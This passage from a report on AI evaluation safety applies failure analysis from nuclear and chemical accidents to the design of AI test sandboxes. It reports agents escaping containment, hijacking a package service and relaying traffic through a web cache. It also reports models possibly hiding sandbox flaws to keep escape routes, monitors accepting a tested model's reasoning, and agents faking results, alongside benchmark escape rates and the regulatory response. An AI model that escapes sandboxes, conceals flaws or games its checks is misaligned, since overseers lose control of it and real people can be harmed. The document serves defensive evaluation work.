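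The strength of that evidence depends on the test. Another generator in the NRC's examples ran for 25 minutes before oil leaked through a plastic shipping plug that staff should have replaced with a metal cap. A brief start, which can satisfy the 24-hour check, would probably not have revealed a similar plug in its partner generator. Likewise, trying to open one website from a sandbox would reveal an open connection but not a flaw that an agent needs days to find.

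The standard calculation updates the chance of failure only for similar parts in one system. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, note that a faulty procedure can also affect equipment outside that group. They propose a model that links failures to their causes, but its published example uses illustrative numbers. The standard calculation's narrow scope matters for AI evaluations, where a sandbox failure can also be a reason to doubt the prompt and alerts that the same people wrote.

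Finding one flaw should also make testers more suspicious of the system that contained it. Suppose one package service in ten is badly built and has a 50% chance of being breached by agents in any given week, while the rest are sound and have a 1% chance. Before any failure, the chance of a breach in the coming week is about 6%. After one breach, the service is probably badly built, and the chance of another breach the following week is about 43%. Repairing the known flaw lowers that figure only if it also makes other flaws less likely.

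### Chernobyl: which protections mattered?

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power its pumps. Soviet experts mostly blamed the operators, partly for disabling safety systems, and an international advisory group largely accepted this account. The group revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

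| Protection | What the first account claimed | What INSAG-7 concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Operators broke the rules by blocking it | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocking it removed a protection that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and a shutdown then might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
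| Shutdown for low water in the steam drums | Operators had disabled it | It was still working at a lower water level, and disabling it would not have affected the accident |
| Minimum number of control rods in the core | Operators broke the limit | They did, and this was much more dangerous than the first account recognised |

Restoring the bypassed protections would therefore probably not have saved the reactor. The withdrawal of the control rods mattered more. In this type of reactor, more steam in the core could increase the power, and pulling out the rods strengthened this effect. The rods also provided the emergency shutdown, but they could not stop the reaction quickly from their fully withdrawn position. As each rod entered the core, a section of graphite below it pushed water out of the bottom, which briefly strengthened the reaction there.

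INSAG-7 describes this effect as probably decisive, although the group could not be certain what started the final surge. Engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected the design. The operators had withdrawn the rods to keep the power up, which made a surge more likely and weakened the system meant to stop it.

The bypasses still showed how lightly the plant's staff treated its safeguards. Emergency cooling was unavailable for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, far longer than the test needed. When the operators could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they decided on the spot to run the test at 200. INSAG-7 says they should have stopped while someone reviewed the change. Plants of this design later adopted a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection.

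### Three Mile Island: a bypass that nobody ended

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three emergency pumps started, but two shut valves blocked the water. An operator noticed and opened the valves eight minutes later. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported in *The Need for Change* (1979) that staff may have left them shut after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag was hanging over one of the lights that showed their position.

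NRC investigators found that the test procedure required shutting both valves at once, which violated the plant's limiting conditions. A single mistake in restoring the system could then have made all three pumps useless.

The commission concluded that the eight-minute delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the operators' confusion. The core was badly damaged mainly because another valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The shut valves are good evidence that people forget to end a bypass, though there is little evidence that forgetting this one caused the accident.

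### Bhopal: several safeguards out together

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people. In 1985, investigations by Union Carbide, the plant's majority owner, and by scientists working for the Indian government described the state of the plant's safeguards.

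The refrigeration system for the liquid had been off since June. Nobody had reset the temperature alarm for the warmer tank, so it gave no useful warning. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, was on standby. The flare tower, which burns it, was missing a section of pipe. The water jets could not reach as high as the gas outlet.

Restoring every safeguard might not have been enough, because the scrubber and flare were designed for much smaller releases. Refrigeration would probably have helped more, by slowing the reaction and giving staff time to respond. Switching off the refrigeration also made the alarm useless, and people reviewing each safeguard separately could easily miss that connection. The plant had stopped producing methyl isocyanate weeks earlier, which apparently made some of the equipment seem unnecessary, but the full tank was still dangerous.

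### Which rules fit an AI evaluation?

Evaluators could adopt several of these rules without knowing Q, β or any other failure statistics. They could decide in advance which safeguards must work for a test to continue, count a barrier as working only if the services it needs also work, and consider all the bypasses together. They could also stop a test when it departs from its plan, and have someone else confirm that each safeguard is back on.

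A lack of long records is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. The NRC's rules for new kinds of reactor, many of which have little operating history, also require limiting conditions (eCFR) and repeat the duty to assess and manage maintenance risk (CustomsMobile, 2026). Still, designers of a new reactor know much more about how its pumps behave than evaluators know about an untested model.

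The allowed outage time is much harder to transfer to AI tests. It works at a nuclear plant because emergencies are rare. If a plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years, the chance of losing it during a three-day repair is about one in 2,400. In a hacking test, evaluators switch off the filter while they ask the model to attack something, so the safeguard is missing when it is most needed. Keeping the test short does not make it much safer if it contains thousands of runs. Irregular completed thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, which would fit within the allowed outage time for one generator.

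A limit on runs would make more sense. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs and two barriers that shared a weakness, the expected number of escapes was 0.108. At that rate, an evaluator willing to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of an escape could make only about 93 runs before adding protection. This limit is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it, and it should be lower if agents can share progress.

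The hazard in an AI evaluation changes with each new model, unlike the hazard at an industrial plant, so approval to bypass a safeguard should expire when the model changes, even if the sandbox stays the same.

Of these rules, authorisation is the easiest to follow without making the work safer. Chernobyl's chief engineer had approved blocking the emergency cooling, but no independent safety body had examined the state the reactor ended up in. A signature on an evaluation plan is similarly weak protection if the signer has the same mistaken beliefs about the network as the people who built the test.

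Evaluators can, however, stop more easily than plant operators. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its pumps must keep running, and its owner loses income while it is off. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert. An evaluator who doubts the remaining barrier usually loses little but time by stopping.

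## How can an evaluator make layers independent and check that they are?

In a closed copy of the test, evaluators can break the first barrier on purpose and let the model attack the second. This directly estimates how often the second barrier fails when the first has failed, without waiting for a real failure.

Some shared weaknesses are cheaper to find on paper. The following procedure for one planned evaluation starts there and then attacks the barriers.

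1. List every safeguard, including the people who respond to alerts, and check that each one works.
2. Mark the safeguards that will be off, and write down why the test needs them off.
3. For each remaining safeguard, write down the services, credentials, administrators, vendor, model family and alert channel it depends on, and how skilled its designers expected the tested model to be.
4. Separate whatever appears on more than one list. If that is impossible, count those safeguards as one.
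5. Add a compensating measure for each safeguard that is off, and check the measure against the same lists.
6. Have a model at least as capable as the one under test attack the containment, first intact and then with one barrier already broken.
7. Decide in advance what will stop the test, and who can stop it without asking permission.

Checking that a safeguard works needs its own step, because gaps can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A tester can try to open a website from the sandbox, and can also stage a forbidden but harmless action to see whether anyone gets an alert.

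Making one list per safeguard shows the same overlaps as comparing the safeguards pair by pair, but takes fewer entries. With six safeguards and seven questions, the lists need 42 entries, while the 15 pairs would need 105.

The lists should also include whatever a barrier lets through, such as OpenAI's package service.

### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to run a new model 2,000 times on a hacking test that needs no internet access. The company's lists, shortened here, look like this.

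| Safeguard | State during the test | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Flags answers without blocking them | Developer's own models, alert inbox |
| Product prompt | Off | – |
| Safety training | On | Developer's own models |
| Sandbox | On | Platform team, administrator login |
| Firewall | On | Platform team, administrator login |
| Monitor | On, and can end a run | Developer's own models, alert inbox |
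| Engineer on call | On | Alert inbox |

The sandbox and the firewall share a login. If the alert inbox fails, the engineer receives no alerts from the classifier or the monitor. Safety training, the classifier and the monitor all depend on models from one developer, and those models may misjudge the same situations.

The company gives the firewall its own login, held by someone outside the platform team. The company also adds a simple rule that ends a run if any traffic leaves the test network, regardless of the model's reasoning. Alerts now also go to the engineer's phone, and a run ends automatically if nobody answers. The test prompt states which machines the model may attack, to compensate for the missing product prompt.

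The company is too small to have a separate team for each barrier, so one platform team still builds both. Before the test starts, the company asks an engineer from another department to check the network. This is weaker than having two teams, but the engineer doesn't start with the platform team's beliefs about what it built.

Suppose the company had attacked its containment before making these changes. The model tries to leave the sandbox 300 times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a sandbox that failed 1% of the time would hold through all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so its true failure rate is probably below 1%. The engineers then place the model outside the sandbox, as if it had escaped, and let it attack the firewall. It gets through on 10 of 50 attempts, each time with the shared login.

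Attacking the firewall from inside the intact sandbox would probably not have revealed this, because the model could not have reached the login. The company might then have multiplied two rates of 1% and concluded that both barriers fail together at most once in 10,000 attempts. The better estimate is up to 0.01 × 0.2, or once in 500 attempts.

After the company separates the logins, the model fails in 300 attempts on the firewall from the same position. Suppose also that a trial suggests the new prompt will reduce escape attempts from 100 to 25 over the whole test. The upper estimate of expected escapes then falls from

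100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2

to

25 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0025.

Separating the logins accounts for a factor of 20, and the prompt accounts for a factor of four. The estimate holds only if runs can't share progress and the model tries as hard in the trial as in the real test.

The company decides to stop the test if either barrier fails, if a shared service crashes, or if anyone changes the model or the network. It will also stop at the 40th escape attempt, even if every attempt has failed. With 25 attempts expected, chance alone would produce 40 or more well under 1% of the time, so reaching 40 would suggest that the estimate from the trial was too low.

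### What tests of containment have found

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation into three kinds. Tooling controls limit which tools a model can use and whether it can run code, host controls keep it from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox, and network controls limit what it can contact. AISI recommends stronger isolation for more capable models and riskier tests. An evaluator can use the three kinds as a checklist for step 1, but all three can still run through one login.

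Evaluators can partly measure how strong the isolation has to be. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 tasks that each required escaping from a container with a known weakness. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a model that escaped the container was still isolated. Each model had five attempts at each task.

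| Model | Most tokens allowed per attempt | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

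The last four percentages follow from the paper's counts of failed attempts, assuming 90 attempts per model. The paper also reports 56% for Opus 4.5.

In March 2026, no model had solved the hardest tasks, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Within about two months of the first results, Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Some of that improvement came from giving the newer models 40 times as many tokens. Whether the improvement came from better models or more tokens matters little to an evaluator, because a hacking test that allows long runs combines the two.

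A containment test should therefore allow the tested model as many tokens as the real evaluation will. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the token limit, and they warn that a lack of escapes at a low limit doesn't rule out a weakness. Many of their shorter attempts cost about a dollar each. If the cost rose in proportion to the limit, an attempt with the higher limit would cost up to about $40. The 600 attempts in the example would then cost up to $24,000, which is a lot for a small tester but modest for a company that trains frontier models.

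Telling Opus 4.5 what the weakness was roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, though the same information made little difference to GPT-5 when both had plenty of tokens. An agent that finds another agent's notes gets a similar advantage. Evaluators who cannot rule out communication between runs should repeat the containment test with notes from earlier attempts.

A model's reluctance to attack a sandbox can make the sandbox look stronger than it is. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have reduced its skill at long tasks. But GPT-5.2 also gave up early in 92% of its failed attempts, and nearly half of its runs contained refusal-like language. A model that declines to attack the sandbox in a trial may behave differently under the real test's prompt, so the trial should match the real test in both the prompt and the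 model's level of safety training.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attacks. They counted these as failures because a crash attracts attention and ends the agent's run. This reasoning holds only if staff treat a crash as a warning. A crash led OpenAI to discover the takeover of its package service in July, but the company restarted its hacking tests within days.

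These success rates measure escapes from containers in which the researchers had put a weakness, so they don't show how often a model would escape from a well-built sandbox. All the successful escapes in the March results used publicly known flaws, whereas OpenAI's agents used previously unknown ones. The benchmark also cannot replace a test of the evaluator's own setup. Even its designers left default login details in the outer virtual machine, and models found and used them.

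Still, the results are strong evidence against relying on a container alone. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it for further isolation.

### What has changed since July 2026

The three organisations whose tests went wrong have all announced changes, and the table compares these with the steps above.

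| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate what safeguards share | Removed the package service and shared login; added a second layer of network controls | Moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation | Adding finer network controls to its simulated networks |
| Compensate for what is off | Monitors the models' reasoning | Live monitor and a stated scope | Live monitoring |
| Attack the containment | Its own models search for weaknesses | The tested model tries to get out first | Has built an escape benchmark, but announced no test for each sandbox |
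| Set a stopping rule | Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Monitor ends a run that leaves its scope | Monitor can flag or block actions; no published threshold |

OpenAI had the most to separate, and its changes address the routes that agents used in July. High-risk model code must now run in virtual machines. OpenAI has also separated its network barriers and added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

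Another shared service could still take the package service's place. High-risk tests may use a service that supplies cached web content if they need it. In May, agents used an earlier web cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face, through which they could reach other sites. OpenAI reduced access to that cache in July. A service that only returned stored pages would be much safer than one that passed on live requests, but OpenAI has not described the new one in enough detail to show how far it can be misused.

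OpenAI's new response times would have helped in July. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The two steps would take about an hour in total, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

However, the pause rule depends on what staff regard as a false alarm. Staff who expect attacks during a hacking test could let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. A written scope would help because staff could then check whether the model had attacked something outside that scope, instead of judging whether the attack was surprising.

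Anthropic's changes come closest to the full procedure. By 31 August it had built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. If the classifier finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic says it follows itself.

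Under these practices, evaluators run tests offline by default and verify before every evaluation that the tests are offline. The tested model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to get out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Evaluators also confirm that each task has a solution. Because the tested model does the probing, the containment test keeps up with each new model's skill. AISI's judgement about internet access had not kept up in this way.

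Prompts should now tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. Unlike the old assurance, this instruction still applies when the connection is open, so the small change removes a dependence that contributed to Anthropic's own incidents.

Irregular has to meet these conditions when it tests Anthropic's unreleased models. Several developers hire Irregular, so better checks there could protect all of them. But Anthropic had only asked its partners for a commitment, and on 31 August it was still writing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards.

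AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, the measure that most directly addresses the decision that caused its incident. It is also checking that its tasks can be solved by the intended route and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. Its live monitoring would probably have shortened the three days during which agents acted against real people, but a monitor still has to distinguish permitted from forbidden internet use when a test makes both possible.

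### What the safeguards still share

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Several of the new safeguards depend on one another.

Developers use their own models both to monitor other models and to test barriers such as sandboxes, but the two uses carry different risks. A monitor from the same family as the tested model may accept its mistaken reasoning, as Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5. When a model is used to attack a sandbox, similarity to the tested model is partly an advantage, because a flaw that the tested model cannot find in a thorough trial is less likely to help it later.

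The main danger in using the tested model this way is that it may not report what it finds. It might conceal a flaw to keep an escape route, or it might just stop searching early. Evaluators could plant known flaws in the sandbox and count how many the model reports. If it reported 18 of 20, they could be fairly confident that it was trying, though it might still miss or conceal a kind of flaw they hadn't planted.

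Testing with models can also miss ordinary mistakes. Anthropic says it has used its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, but its August review still found misconfigurations that models had exploited. A person with a checklist might have caught some of them, and would probably miss different things than a model would.

Evaluators share tools as well. AISI has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and the testing organisation Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing software. This probably gives all of them better sandboxes than they would have built alone, and more people to notice a flaw. But a flaw that nobody notices could affect tests at all four organisations. AISI's design keeps the program that controls the test outside the sandbox, but AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day attack that program through the messages it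 exchanges with the sandbox.

The human response to alerts may also have become more centralised. OpenAI is giving specific teams responsibility for misbehaving models, which should help early warnings reach the right leaders. But the monitors all send their alerts to one system, so a fault there could block alerts from several monitors at once. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. That would help if an engineer is absent, but it might not trigger if the alert never leaves the monitor.

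Developers still largely control the investigation of their own failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. These records would begin to supply the failure data that AI safeguards lack.

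### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the EU was investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic had met their obligations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

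Both companies had already given documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. They included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

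Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales. In extreme cases it can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, as the head of the AI Office explained in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

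The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this research exemption means the Act doesn't cover the companies' tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

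The lawyers' argument is strongest for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI sells that model, although the tested version had fewer safeguards than the product. How much of the incident the law covers could depend on whether that version counts as the same model and whether it matters when the product went on sale.

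Timing may complicate the cases further. The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The known break-ins all happened before then. Developers may use the code to show that they comply, or choose another way.

If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Act would not directly govern the stage when developers know least about a model and most often switch off its safeguards. Regulators could still examine how a company had assessed the risks of the models it later sold. That would let them review some evaluations indirectly, but not those of a model that stays inside the company.

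US law requires less. IAPS, a think tank that wants policymakers to regulate the internal use of AI, writes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did.

California's SB 53 comes closer to covering internal tests. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the incidents they must report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report a break-in that exposed private data but hurt nobody, even if it showed that two safeguards had failed together.
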